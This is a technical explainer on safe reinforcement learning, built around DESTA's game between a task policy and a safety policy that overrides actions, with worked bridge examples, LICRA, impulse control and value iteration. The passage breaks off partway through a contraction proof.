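# Safe reinforcement learning as a game between a task policy and a safety policy that can take control

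## Safe reinforcement learning and games: the terms needed

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers use it for robots, game-playing programs and industrial controllers. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements to limit harm. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines it as dealing with safety constraints during both learning and deployment.

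Safety during learning is a separate concern because an agent that doesn't yet know what an action does finds out by taking it. *DESTA* (Mguni, Islam and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a flying robot that tries high speeds, crashes, and is permanently out of service. Standard algorithms mostly optimise task performance and don't guarantee safety during training or after deployment (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*). A designer can subtract a penalty from the reward for each crash, but the agent still has to crash a few times to learn about the penalty, and somebody has to decide how many successful deliveries make up for one crash.

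One family of methods uses two policies, or rules for choosing actions. The task policy maximises reward, while the safety policy minimises harm and replaces the task policy's action with its own when danger is near. In one such method, DESTA (Distributive Exploration Safety Training Algorithm), the safety policy incurs a fixed penalty for each override. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) takes a related approach, training a task policy alongside a backup policy that maximises the probability of staying safe. Using two policies avoids having to balance reward against harm inside a single objective. However, the policies have different aims and control the same agent, so what is best for either depends on what the other does, which is the kind of situation game theory studies.

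### One learner

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process (MDP), written $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same state.

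The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes a reward $t$ steps ahead count $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much. According to Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, $\gamma$ can also be read as the probability that the process continues after the current move. On either reading, a distant disaster counts for less than an immediate one, just as a distant reward does.

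The value function is the expected discounted total from a given state:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

The Q-function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same expectation with the first action fixed at $a$ and the policy $\pi$ followed from then on. Deciding whether to override an action requires comparing it with another action in the same state, and the Q-function makes this comparison possible.

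The last term is the safety cost $L(s,a) \ge 0$, a number the environment returns separately from the reward when a step is unsafe. It is often 1 on an unsafe step and 0 otherwise.

With a reward and a safety cost in hand, one can maximise the reward subject to a limit $d$ on the cost. The result is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP):

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t L(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

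The designer no longer sets a penalty for each crash but must set a limit on total harm, and it is easy to state that limit in the wrong units. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes that many tasks limit the undiscounted total over an episode (one run from start to finish), although the formal objective uses a discounted total. For example, a limit of 25 over an episode of 1,000 steps, spread evenly, allows 0.025 per step, which gives a discounted total of only about 2.5 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Using 25 in the discounted formula would therefore allow ten times the intended harm.

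### Two players

A Markov game is an MDP in which two or more players act, each with its own reward. With two players, the transition probabilities are $P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$ and the rewards are $R_1(s, a_1, a_2)$ and $R_2(s, a_1, a_2)$. Each player $i$ has a value function $V_i^{\pi_1,\pi_2}$ that depends on both players' policies.

A best response is a policy that does as well as possible against the other player's fixed policy. For player 1, $\pi_1$ is a best response to $\pi_2$ if no other policy $\pi_1'$ gives a higher $V_1^{\pi_1',\pi_2}$. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing only its own policy.

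A game with one state and two actions per policy is enough to show how much depends on the rewards. Suppose a delivery robot approaches a crossing. The task policy picks Fast or Slow, and at the same time the safety policy picks Wait or Brake. Each cell of the table lists the task policy's reward first and the safety policy's second. Going fast without braking causes harm of 4, and braking lowers the safety policy's reward by 1 whether or not it was needed.

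| | Wait | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3, −4 | 0, −1 |
| Slow | 2, 0 | 1, −1 |

This is a general-sum game, meaning that the two rewards don't have to add up to a fixed total, and the players' interests partly conflict and partly agree. The safety policy does better braking when the robot goes fast and not braking when it goes slow. The task policy does better going slow when the safety policy brakes and going fast when it doesn't. No pair of fixed choices is therefore stable. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random, with the task policy going fast a quarter of the time and the safety policy braking half the time. Neither player can then do better by changing only its own strategy, but the robot still goes fast with no braking one time in eight, so an equilibrium doesn't guarantee safety.

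In a zero-sum game one player's gain is always the other's loss. Keep the task policy's rewards and make the safety policy's their negatives. Braking is now the better choice in both rows, the task policy's best answer is Slow, and the equilibrium is a safety policy that brakes a robot which was endangering nobody. That would be a silly design for a safety policy, whose aim is not to deny the task policy its reward. (It is a sensible model of an attacker.)

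In a shared-reward game, both players receive the same reward. If that reward is the sum of the two entries in the cell, the equilibrium once again depends on how heavily harm is weighted against deliveries. The equilibrium is Slow and Wait, which looks ideal, when the harm is set at 4, but it becomes Fast and Wait when the harm is set at 0.5.

The outcome also depends on who moves first. If the safety policy in the general-sum table sees the robot's choice before making its own, it can brake only when the robot goes fast. The task policy then gets 0 from Fast and 2 from Slow, so it chooses Slow and the harm disappears at equilibrium. In DESTA, too, the safety policy observes the proposed action before it acts. Littman notes that in zero-sum games with simultaneous moves, the best policy may have to be random, as in rock, paper, scissors, but that with alternating turns some deterministic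 policy always does at least as well as any random one.

Littman's paper brought Markov games into reinforcement learning but treated only the two-player zero-sum case. *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information*, a 1998 thesis summary, extended the framework to general-sum games, which include the game between a task policy and a safety policy.

### Four things "safe" can mean

Papers on safe reinforcement learning use one word for at least four different promises.

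| Promise | Condition |
|---|---|
| Expected-cost limit | the expected total safety cost is at most $d$ |
| Failure-probability limit | the probability of any failure in an episode is at most $\delta$ |
| Zero failure probability | the probability of any failure, ever, is 0 |
| Worst-case safety | no failure, whatever an opponent or disturbance from a stated set does |

A CMDP constrains the expected cost, which can be the same for policies that fail in very different ways. Suppose the limit is 1, each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and there is no discounting. A policy with one unsafe step in every episode meets the limit, and so does a policy with 100 unsafe steps in one episode out of 100 and none in the rest, because both have an expected cost of 1. If any unsafe step counts as a failure, the failure probability is 1 for the first policy and 0.01 for the second, so a designer who wanted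 at most 0.05 would accept only the second. If one unsafe step scratches the robot and a hundred in a row wreck it, the same designer might well prefer the first.

The gap appears in trained policies too. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, evaluated five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode. On the one task where they compared all five, only constrained policy optimization (CPO) kept its mean cost within the limit, at 19, but the worst tenth of its episodes had a mean cost of 139. CPO also barely did the task. Its return (total reward) was 2.9, while three of the other algorithms reached about 25.

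A tight enough limit on expected cost also limits the probability of failure. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the probability of any unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, if the count is undiscounted. An expected-cost limit of 0.05 therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most 0.05. It also rules out a policy with 100 unsafe steps in one episode out of 100, which a probability limit of 0.05 would allow. With an expected-cost limit of 1 or more, the inequality gives no useful bound, because every probability is at most 1. Mestres and colleagues also treat the two constraints as related but not equivalent.

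The expected discounted total cost equals the probability of a violation only in special cases, though Mguni and colleagues write that the two are equal whenever the cost is 0 or 1. Suppose one episode in a hundred contains a violation, and $\gamma = 0.99$. If the violation is a single crash at step 50, the discounted total is about 0.006. If the agent instead spends the first 100 steps in a forbidden zone, the total is about 0.63. The probability of a violation is 0.01 in both cases. Goodall and Belardinelli avoid the problem by using a form of discounting that gives every violating run the same cost, no matter when the violation occurs.

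A failure-probability limit has a weakness of its own, which is that it applies per episode. A robot with a 1% chance of failure in each episode has about a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 independent episodes. Where a single failure would be a catastrophe, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, argue that the probability has to be exactly zero:

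$$\Pr[\,s_t \notin F \ \text{for all } t\,] = 1,$$

where $F$ is the set of failure states. It is easy to confuse this with the formulation in *Saute RL* (2022), which requires the cost limit to hold with probability 1. With a limit of 25, that formulation rules out an episode with 100 unsafe steps but still permits 25 of them in every episode.

A guarantee of zero failure probability is relative to a model of the environment. If a gust of wind has some chance of occurring in the model, the policy must survive it. If the model leaves out the gust, the guarantee doesn't cover it. Worst-case safety uses a set of possible disturbances instead of probabilities. The designer specifies which gusts, pushes or opposing moves are possible, and the policy must avoid failure under any sequence of them, however unlikely or adversarial. The two guarantees are equivalent when there are finitely many states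 and the model gives every disturbance in the set a positive probability at every step. Oh and colleagues aim for this case, with probabilities for the reward and strict bounds for the harm.

Good results against ordinary opponents are poor evidence of worst-case performance. In 1994 Littman used ordinary Q-learning (which learns the Q-function from experience) to train a player for a small grid version of soccer against a copy of itself. The player won 99.5% of its completed games against a random opponent and 76.3% against a hand-written one. Littman then froze the player and trained a challenger to beat it. The frozen player won none of its games against the challenger, because Q-learning produces a deterministic policy and every deterministic attack in that game has a perfect defence.

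### During training and after it

Each of these promises can cover the finished policy alone or every policy the learner uses on the way there. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the stronger version of the expected-cost promise as a condition on the policy $\pi_n$ used in each training episode:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}\Big[\sum_t L(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d \quad \text{for every } n = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

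They note that many CMDP algorithms ensure safety only once learning has converged. In a 2024 survey, Wachi and colleagues sorted several dozen methods by whether they aim for safety during training or after convergence. Methods that limit total cost typically aimed for safety after convergence, and the survey lists no theoretical safety guarantee for some of the best known, including CPO. Methods that constrain every step more often had guarantees during training.

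The harm from failures during training depends on where the training happens. A crash in a simulator damages nothing, and an agent that learns from recorded data takes no actions while it learns. On real hardware, a 1% chance of breaking a robot in each episode means about 100 broken robots over 10,000 training episodes.

Safety from the first episode requires prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues point out that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about the environment. Two environments can agree on everything the agent has seen so far and differ only in what the next untried action does. Their guarantee therefore assumes a rough model with a known bound on its error, plus at least one policy that is safe under every environment within that bound. Goodall and Belardinelli guarantee safety from the start of training only in the version of their method that knows the transition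 probabilities. The versions that must learn about the environment get weaker, statistical or long-run guarantees. DESTA assumes no prior model of the environment and no list of unsafe states, so Mguni and colleagues aim to minimise violations during training rather than rule them out.

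## A game between a task policy and a safety policy that can intervene

DESTA treats an override as a move in a Markov game. The game has two players, which Mguni and colleagues call the Task Agent and the Safety Agent, but three policies, because the safety player decides both whether to take control and what to do with it. In state $s_t$:

- the task policy $\pi$ proposes an action $a_t$;
- the safety action policy proposes an action $b_t$, from a set that may be smaller than the task policy's;
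- the intervention policy $\mathfrak{g}$ sets $g_t$ to 1 for an override and 0 for none.

The last two serve the same objective, so one can speak of a single safety policy except where the difference matters. Write $u_t$ for the executed action. Then

$$u_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if } g_t = 0,\\ b_t & \text{if } g_t = 1,\end{cases} \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, u_t).$$

The environment responds only to $u_t$. A proposal that the safety policy replaces has no effect on the next state, the reward or the safety cost. (Mguni and colleagues write this rule with an indicator that equals 1 whenever the safety player's action belongs to its allowed set. Its proposals always belong to that set, so on a literal reading the safety policy would be in control at every step. The variable $g_t$ does the job they evidently intend.)

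Each player maximises its own discounted total:

$$V_1 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,u_t)\Big], \qquad V_2 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(-L(s_t,u_t) - c\,g_t\big)\Big].$$

The constant $c > 0$ is the intervention cost, measured in the same units as the safety cost $L$. It counts only against the safety player. The task policy receives the environment's reward for the executed action, even when the safety policy chose that action.

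### The bridge example

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a river and makes only one decision, which route to take. The short route, over an old bridge, gives a reward of 10 but has a 10% chance of a hazard with a safety cost of 100. The detour gives a reward of 6 and is safe. The robot receives the reward of 10 whether or not the hazard occurs, so the hazard affects $L$ but not $R$.

| What happens | Task policy's reward | Safety policy's expected reward | Sum at $c = 5$ |
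|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy proposes the bridge, no override | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Task policy proposes the bridge, safety policy overrides | 6 | $-c$ | 1 |
| Task policy proposes the detour, no override | 6 | 0 | 6 |

A task policy that maximises reward proposes the bridge. The safety policy then compares an expected loss of 10 with a guaranteed loss of $c$. It overrides if $c$ is below 10, accepts the 10% risk if $c$ is above 10, and has no preference if $c$ is exactly 10.

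The safety policy's decision does not depend on the 4 in lost reward, so it treats a robot carrying blood to a hospital the same as a robot carrying a pizza. It would still override at $c = 5$ if the short route gave a reward of 1,000, and it would still allow the crossing at $c = 12$ if the detour gave a reward of 9.99.

The sums in the last column differ, so this is a general-sum game. The players' interests sometimes conflict. At $c = 5$, overriding a crossing lowers the task policy's payoff by 4 and raises the safety policy's by 5. But the task policy gets 6 whether it proposes the detour itself or is forced to take it, and the safety policy's payoff is 5 higher when it doesn't have to intervene.

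### What the separation is for

Mguni and colleagues model safety on reflexes, such as the diving reflex, which overrides an animal's normal regulation of its body when it is short of oxygen under water. They want a similarly separate system to handle safety, instead of a single objective that weighs reward against harm.

The bridge example supports them in one respect, since no amount of reward changes whether the safety policy allows a risk. But the designer still has to make a trade-off when choosing $c$, which sets how much expected harm an override must prevent. The designer also loses the option, available with a single objective, of accepting a tiny risk for an enormous gain.

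This setup is also practical because the safety policy needs the task policy's behaviour but not its training method. The task policy can therefore be one that somebody trained earlier for reward alone, or one that isn't learned at all. In one test, Mguni and colleagues used Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, as the task policy and used reinforcement learning only for the safety decisions.

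DESTA also requires the safety policy's actions to be deterministic. A learner explores by choosing some actions at random, and near a cliff a random action may be fatal, so exploration stops when the safety policy takes over. In theory this restriction does little harm, because against a fixed task policy the safety policy faces an ordinary MDP, where some deterministic policy is always optimal. A learner that never explores would normally have trouble finding out which actions are safe, but DESTA's safety policy can also learn from the steps on which the task policy was exploring.

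### One training step

DESTA's Algorithm 1 repeats the following at every time step.

1. Sample a task action $a_t$, a safety action $b_t$ and an intervention decision $g_t$, each from its own policy given $s_t$.
2. Execute $a_t$ if $g_t = 0$ and $b_t$ if $g_t = 1$.
3. Observe the next state, the reward $R(s_t,u_t)$ and the safety cost $L(s_t,u_t)$.
4. Compute a reward for each learner and store the step.

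After the episode, the algorithm updates the policies from the stored steps. The rewards, as Mguni and colleagues describe them in the text, are these:

| Learner | What it chooses | Its reward for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy | $a_t$ | $R(s_t,u_t)$ |
| Safety action policy | $b_t$ | $-L(s_t,u_t) - c\,g_t$ |
| Intervention policy | $g_t$ | $-L(s_t,u_t) - c\,g_t$ |

On a trip in the bridge example with $c = 5$, if the task policy proposes the bridge and the safety policy overrides it, the task policy receives 6 and the two safety learners receive −5 each. If there is no override and the hazard occurs, the task policy receives 10 and the safety learners receive −100. The hazard occurs on one crossing in ten, and the safety learners receive 0 on the others, so they need a fair number of crossings to learn that the bridge is worth −10 on average.

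All three learners use soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that can learn from stored experience regardless of which policy chose the actions. The learners can therefore share data, so the task policy's data include actions it never proposed. The safety policy is defined as deterministic, but SAC rewards randomness and Algorithm 1 samples the safety action from a distribution. An implementer who wants a deterministic safety policy has to add that separately, for example by always taking the most probable action.

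The printed listing computes the task policy's reward but doesn't store it, and it never updates the task policy. On its own, it therefore trains a safety policy around a fixed task policy. Training both at once requires adding the task policy's update, as the text describes.

### Impulse control

The idea that a player chooses when to act as well as how comes from impulse control, a branch of control theory for systems that mostly run by themselves. Cao, Dong and Yang (2025), in *A Two-fold Randomization Framework for Impulse Control Problems*, describe a policy as a list of pairs $(\tau_n, \xi_n)$: the time of the $n$th intervention and the size of the jump it causes in the state. The controller minimises

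$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\int_0^\infty e^{-rt} f(X_t)\,dt + \sum_n e^{-r\tau_n}\, l(\xi_n)\Big],$$

where $f$ is a running cost that depends on the state $X_t$, $l$ is the cost of an intervention, and the discount rate $r$ plays the part of $\gamma$ in continuous time.

The textbook case is a firm managing its cash. Holding too much or too little is expensive, and each transfer carries a fixed fee. In the best-known solution, the firm leaves the balance alone while it stays between a lower limit $d$ and an upper limit $u$. When the balance reaches $d$, the firm tops it up to a higher level $D$, and when it reaches $u$, the firm brings it down to a lower level $U$. The firm doesn't top up to just above $d$ because it would soon have to pay the fee again.

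The controller decides whether to act by comparing the value of waiting with the value of making the best possible intervention now and continuing optimally afterwards. The second value is $\mathcal{M}V$, where $V$ is the value function and $\mathcal{M}$ is the intervention operator. Intervening now is always an option, so $V \ge \mathcal{M}V$ in every state for a controller who maximises, as *Regression Monte Carlo for Impulse Control* (2022) sets out. $\mathcal{M}V$ is therefore a lower bound, or "obstacle", for the value function, and the controller intervenes where the two are equal. Mguni and colleagues characterise DESTA's interventions by an obstacle condition of this kind.

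Control theorists studied games with impulses before DESTA. *A zero-sum stochastic differential game with impulses, precommitment, and unrestricted cost functions* (2016) has one player who uses impulses and one who acts continuously. In *Nonzero-sum stochastic differential games with impulse controls* (2016), both players use impulses, their payoffs need not sum to zero, and each intervention imposes a cost on the player who makes it and benefits the opponent. DESTA also has general-sum payoffs, with one player that acts at every step and another that chooses when to act, but the intervention cost is not part of the task policy's payoff.

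Between interventions in DESTA, the task policy chooses the actions, whereas in ordinary impulse control the system evolves by itself, as the firm's cash balance does. If the task policy is fixed, one can include its behaviour in the transition probabilities, which leaves a standard problem with one controller. If it is still learning, the system keeps changing while the safety policy tries to work out when to intervene. Each override also replaces only one action, so getting out of danger may take several overrides, whereas an impulse moves the state straight to a chosen point.

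*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models the supervision of an AI agent as impulse control, with one region where the agent runs freely and another where the controller intervenes. The controller can hold an action for human review, roll it back or slow the agent down. The relative costs of these options determine the boundary between the regions, and therefore when the controller intervenes. Only removing the action in advance works for irreversible harm. DESTA's overrides come before execution, so they are at least the right type of intervention for such cases.

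### When an override is worth its cost

Hold the task policy fixed. Let $J(s)$ be the smallest expected discounted total, of safety costs and intervention costs together, that the safety policy can achieve from state $s$. If the robot executes $u$ now, and one leaves out any charge for overriding at this step, the total is

$$K(s,u) = L(s,u) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[J(s') \mid s,u\big].$$

Letting the proposal $a$ through costs $K(s,a)$. Overriding it with the best safety action $b$ costs $c + K(s,b)$. The safety policy should therefore override when

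$$K(s,a) - K(s,b) > c.$$

Both terms on the left include the cost of later overrides. To separate these, write $K = H + cN$, where $H$ is the expected discounted safety cost and $N$ the expected discounted number of later overrides. The condition becomes

$$H(s,a) - H(s,b) > c\,\big[1 + N(s,b) - N(s,a)\big].$$

If the override leaves the expected number of later overrides unchanged, the bracket equals 1, and the safety policy should intervene only if doing so reduces the expected discounted safety cost by more than $c$. The bridge example meets this condition because the trip has only one decision. In that example, $H(s,a) = 10$ and $H(s,b) = 0$.

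The bracket matters when one override isn't enough to keep the robot off the bridge. Suppose the detour takes three steps and the task policy tries to turn back towards the bridge at each one. The safety policy must then override it three times, which is worth it (ignoring discounting) only if $3c < 10$. The task policy's repeated attempts to turn back therefore lower the threshold for $c$ from 10 to about 3.3, even though the bridge is as dangerous as before.

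Small risks can add up because the rule weighs each override separately. Suppose a robot crosses twenty bridges in a row, each with a 4% chance of the same hazard, and continues after any hazard. Overriding the task policy at one bridge lowers the expected safety cost by 4, so at $c = 5$ the safety policy never intervenes. The expected safety cost of the trip is then 80, and the chance of at least one hazard is about 56%. If a single override at the start could steer the robot away from all twenty bridges, it would lower the expected safety cost by 80, and the safety policy would intervene. The safety policy therefore plans ahead, as Mguni and colleagues emphasise, but planning helps only when the overrides needed to avoid the hazards cost less than the safety cost they prevent.

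Discounting also favors late intervention. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c = 5$, delaying an override by ten steps reduces its discounted penalty by about 0.48. For a hazard with a penalty of 100, that offsets nearly half a percentage point of extra risk. If waiting carries no extra risk, the optimal safety policy always waits. Waiting is harmless with an exact model of the danger, but with learned estimates it leaves less room for error.

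Mguni and colleagues chose values of $c$ that are small relative to the penalties for harm. In their version of Frozen Lake, a grid world where the agent must avoid dangerous squares, the penalty for visiting such a square is 10 and $c$ is 0.1. If the safety policy receives those numbers unscaled, an override is worthwhile once it lowers the expected number of visits by more than 0.01. In their route-finding task, the penalty for a violation is 100 and $c$ is 5, so the threshold is 0.05. With these settings, an optimal safety policy tolerates a little risk per step. How much it tolerates depends only on the ratio of $c$ to the penalty, so doubling both would not change when it intervenes.

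The inequality describes what an optimal safety policy would do, but DESTA's code doesn't check it directly. Mguni and colleagues report that learning the value functions while using them to decide when to intervene was unstable, so they train a separate policy to make that decision, using the reward in the table above. This policy can approach the threshold rule, but it isn't guaranteed to follow it at any given point in training.

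### Where the text and the formulas disagree

Mguni and colleagues write that the intervention policy observes both proposed actions before it decides. But they define it as a function of the state alone, $\mathfrak{g}: \mathcal{S} \to \{0,1\}$, and Algorithm 1 samples its decision using only the state. Their formula for the optimal intervention has only the state on the left side but both the state and the action on the right.

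The discrepancy doesn't matter when the task policy is fixed and deterministic, because the state already determines the proposal. It matters when the task policy is random, as one trained with SAC is. Suppose the task policy proposes the bridge on a share $q$ of trips and the detour on the rest, with $c = 5$. An intervention policy that observes the proposal overrides only the bridge trips, for an average loss of $5q$. One that observes only the state must either never override, for an expected loss of $10q$ from harm, or override every time, for a loss of 5.

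| Share of bridge proposals | Decision sees the proposal | Decision sees only the state |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | overrides the bridge trips; average cost 1.5, no hazards | never overrides; average cost 3, hazard on 3% of trips |
| 80% | overrides the bridge trips; average cost 4, no hazards | always overrides; average cost 5, no hazards |

When the robot proposes the crossing 80% of the time, the state-only version also intervenes needlessly on the one trip in five when the robot has chosen the detour. At 30%, it lets through crossings that the threshold rule would stop. Exploration makes a task policy most random early in training, which is when DESTA is supposed to be limiting violations. The order of play changes too. A safety policy that sees the proposed action moves second, as when the robot at the crossing had to commit itself before the safety policy braked, but one that sees only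 the state in effect moves at the same time as the task policy. It is easy to fix this by giving the intervention policy the proposed action as an input, but somebody reimplementing DESTA from the listing would leave that input out.

The sign of the intervention cost also changes. The safety player's objective and Algorithm 1 both subtract a positive $c$, but Mguni and colleagues later give the intervention policy's reward as $-L + c$ when it overrides. The proofs in the appendix also add $c$ but assume it is negative, so it is again a penalty. The values listed for the experiments are positive, from 0.1 to 5.

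Combining the plus sign with those positive settings would reward the safety policy for intervening. In the bridge example with $c = 5$, an override would receive +5 whatever the task policy proposed, while not intervening would receive −10 or 0. The safety policy would therefore make every decision, and the task policy would have no influence. *Nonzero-sum stochastic games and mean-field games with impulse controls* (2019) explains more generally that without a penalty for intervening, the game degenerates because players can do better by intervening continuously. The objective, the algorithm and the claim that interventions are selective all require $c$ to be a penalty, so the plus sign is most likely left over from the appendix's convention.

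Algorithm 1 has another slip in the safety action policy's reward. It subtracts a cost $c(a)$ that depends on the executed action, but omits the factor that makes this cost zero when there is no override. If the cost applied at every step, it would not affect the choice of action in episodes of fixed length, since it would be the same for every action. It would matter in tasks where a crash ends the episode, because crashing would avoid the cost of later steps. At $c = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a hundred further steps would add a discounted cost of about 317, so the safety policy would prefer a crash with a penalty of 100.

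The intervention operator has a similar problem. Mguni and colleagues describe it as measuring future safety costs after an override, but their formula contains the task reward $R$ and draws the action from the task policy. Read literally, the formula would make the safety policy base its overrides on task reward, so the lost 4 in the bridge example would affect its decision. Replacing $R$ with $-L$ and using the safety policy's action makes the formula match the stated objective.

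### Costly actions with a single agent

Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022), in *Timing is Everything*, apply the same division between "when" and "how" to one agent with one goal. Their method is LICRA, short for Learnable Impulse Control Reinforcement Algorithm. Here every action has a price, such as fuel, wear or a broker's fee, and the agent can always choose a null action, which is free. It maximises

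$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t) - c(s_t,a_t)\,\mathbf{1}[a_t \neq 0]\big)\Big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[a_t \neq 0]$ equals 1 when the agent acts and 0 when it doesn't. One policy proposes an action and another decides whether to execute it or do nothing. Since both serve the same objective, there is no conflict of interest, and the lost reward that DESTA's safety policy disregards counts in full. LICRA's listing also keeps the action policy's data to steps on which the agent executed its proposal, whereas DESTA's learners use every step.

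A six-by-six grid illustrates the benefit of choosing when to act. The agent starts at (0,0) and earns a reward at (5,5). Every move incurs a penalty of 1, whatever its length, and a wind near the start pushes the agent one square diagonally at each step. The best plan is to do nothing for two steps while the wind carries the agent to (2,2), then make one long jump to the goal.

An ordinary learner could in principle discover the same plan, because doing nothing is one of its available actions. The difficulty is with continuous actions. A policy that picks an acceleration at random from a range will almost never pick exactly zero, so it pays the fixed cost at nearly every step. A separate yes-or-no decision makes zero easy to choose. (The same goes for a safety policy that outputs corrections from a continuous range, which would hardly ever leave the task policy entirely alone.)

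In the 2022 experiments, LICRA helped most where the fixed cost of acting was a burden. On a simulated motorway with a charge for each use of the accelerator or brake, LICRA built on PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, finished with a score of 2.63, against 0.24 for PPO alone. In a lunar-landing task, LICRA with SAC scored 98.0 and SAC alone 61.2. LICRA with PPO scored 58.8 there, slightly below SAC alone, so the choice of underlying algorithm mattered about as much as the timing decision. These scores are averages over five or six training runs, in environments that Mguni and colleagues modified to include the kind of cost LICRA is designed for.

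Another of their tests comes close to the threshold rule. A car had to keep up its speed through three zones, each with a different penalty for going too slowly, and each acceleration had a fixed cost. As they raised that cost, the agent prioritized avoiding violations in the zone with the highest penalty.

Later work has extended both parts of the method. Cao and colleagues randomise the timing and size of interventions so that a learner can explore both. They prove that, under boundedness assumptions, the optimal value approaches that of the classical problem as the randomness shrinks to zero, and they test the method numerically on a simple linear model. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) adds interventions whose effects persist. At each step the agent can make an immediate intervention, make a lasting one or do nothing, and the state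 includes the remaining effects of earlier interventions. In DESTA, an override has no lasting effect beyond the state it leads to.

LICRA can also limit the number of actions instead of pricing them, or do both. With a budget of $n$ actions, Mguni and colleagues add a counter to the state,

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - g_t, \qquad z_0 = n,$$

where $g_t$ is 1 if the agent acts, and they replace the reward with a large penalty $-\Delta$ whenever the counter is below zero. The policy can then depend on how many actions remain. They state that LICRA satisfies the budget with probability 1. That holds for the optimal policy if $\Delta$ is large enough, and the agent can always comply because doing nothing is always possible. A learner that hasn't yet met the penalty can still overspend during training.

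A budget on overrides changes the threshold rule, because an override used now is not available later. Suppose the safety policy has one override left and no intervention cost, and the robot will reach a bridge with a 10% chance of a hazard and then one with a 30% chance. Overriding at the first bridge avoids an expected cost of 10 but leaves an expected cost of 30 at the second, so the safety policy should let the first crossing go ahead. Rationing makes sense for fuel, since an agent that has used up its allowance just coasts. It is harder to justify for safety, because once the override is gone, the task policy's action goes through at every later bridge, however dangerous.

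## What has been proved and measured for the intervention game

Mguni and colleagues support DESTA with three theorems, a proposition and experiments in three small environments. The theorems assume a fixed task policy and cover only the safety policy's response to it.

### The best reply to a fixed task policy

Let $v(s)$ be an estimate of the safety player's value in state $s$, that is, minus the expected discounted total of safety and intervention costs. With safety costs in place of the misprinted task reward, the intervention operator is

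$$(\mathcal{M}v)(s) = \max_b \big\{ -L(s,b) - c + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,b] \big\},$$

and the Bellman operator, which looks one step ahead and takes the better of the two options, is

$$(Tv)(s) = \max\Big\{ (\mathcal{M}v)(s),\ \ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[-L(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,a]\big] \Big\}.$$

The first option is to override now, and the second is to let the task policy's action through. Theorem 1 states that for every task policy $\pi$ and every starting guess $v$,

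$$\lim_{k\to\infty} T^k v = \max_{\sigma,\,\mathfrak{g}} V_2^{\pi,(\sigma,\mathfrak{g})},$$

where $\sigma$ is the safety action policy and $\mathfrak{g}$ the intervention policy. In words, applying $T$ over and over to any guess leads to the value of the best possible safety policy against $\pi$. This procedure is value iteration.

Adding a fork to the bridge example shows how this works. The task policy always heads for the bridge. An override at the fork sends the robot on the detour and adds $c = 5$ to the total. An override on the bridge makes the robot brake halfway across but leaves a 4% chance of the hazard, so the expected total is 5 + 4 = 9, compared with 10 for letting it cross. The trip ends after the bridge or the detour, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the starting guess is 0 everywhere.

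| Round | Fork: let through | Fork: override | Bridge: let through | Bridge: override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −5 | −10 | −9 |
| 2 | −8.91 | −5 | −10 | −9 |
| 3 | −8.91 | −5 | −10 | −9 |

In round 1 the fork looks harmless because nothing bad happens there. In round 2 the bridge's value of −9, discounted by one step, is counted at the fork, so overriding there becomes the better choice. Round 3 changes nothing, so the best reply is to turn the robot away at the fork.

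Value iteration works from any starting guess because $T$ is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together:

$$\max_s |Tv(s) - Tv'(s)| \le \gamma\, \max_s |v(s) - v'(s)|.$$

Suppose $v$ and $v'$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state. Each option uses the guess only through the term $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$, so the value of each option changes by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$ when one swaps $v$ for $v'$. The costs $L$ and $c$ are the same in both cases and cancel. The larger of two numbers can't change by more than the bigger of the two changes:

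$$|\max\{x,y\} - \max\{x',y'\}| \le \max\{|x-x'|,\,|y-y'|\}.$$

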